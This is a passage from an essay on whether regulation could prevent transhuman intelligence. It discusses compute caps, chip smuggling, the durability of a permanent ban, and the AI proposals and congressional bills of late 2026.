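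Better algorithms would weaken the limit. If they kept improving 3.5-fold a year, after five years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as Grok 4's did. The draft therefore restricts research as well. A ban on large experiments would slow this progress, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research.

Tens of millions of AI chips are already in use, and a single one is easy to smuggle. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in Congress over Nvidia chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. States have broken stricter agreements than export rules. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest programme ever to make them.

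To prevent transhuman intelligence for good, a ban would also have to cover the biological routes. A laboratory that selects or edits embryos is much easier to hide than a data centre. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The Chinese authorities found out only after the birth and later imprisoned him.

Bostrom adds that giving up a technology would have to be global and permanent, with no country or underground movement able to continue developing it for tens of thousands of years or more. He also notes that surveillance or mind control strong enough to enforce such a decision might change the human condition as deeply as the technology it was meant to prevent.

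A ban with a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But a ban might become more secure with age. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every century, the ban would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting forever, so a permanent ban is unlikely but not absurd.

### The proposals of late 2026

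In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing means choosing how fast progress goes, unlike a pause, which stops progress and later resumes it. He expects governments to try pacing soon but complains that nobody knows how it would work.

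OpenAI's leaders went further in November and proposed limits on the level of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity comes from the penalty that developers reduce in training, and equals

e^(average penalty per token).

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at hard tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone might miss some of the gains that matter.

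On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The proposal has no legal force and does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

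It also would not necessarily prevent transhuman intelligence. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and a limit on how far machines may exceed people could still let them do so by some margin. Their argument for shared rules also partly supports Vinge. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants common limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

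None of the three AI bills before Congress has become law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in July to require independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

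The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The text that followed in early December is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a federal agency, CAISI, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

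A limit on the rate of growth only delays transhuman intelligence, unless the permitted rate falls to zero and stays there. An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, although it would slow them if Lifland and colleagues are right about how much those developers borrow from American work.

### When a recession changes the law

Economic and political causes are hard to separate when one leads to the other. The financial crisis of 2008 led to much stricter American banking rules two years later. A slump that people blamed on AI could likewise lead to a ban, particularly as voters already want the next president to support a slowdown, according to a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite. A recession could also have the opposite effect if a government dropped its restrictions in the hope of faster growth.

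Economic and political causes can be hard to separate, as the history of nuclear power shows. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, stricter safety rules raised costs further. Regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and historians still argue about how much of this was due to economics and how much to politics. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, and China later built dozens, so the American halt did not end the technology.

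It is fairer to count a ban against the thesis when an economic course would make it likely on its own than to call every halt political, which would protect the thesis from any counterexample. Chalmers avoided a similar trick when he refused to define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, which would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. A deep slump might well make a ban likely in one or more countries. But to block transhuman intelligence, it would have to produce a ban that covered every country and every route and stayed in force long after the slump ended.
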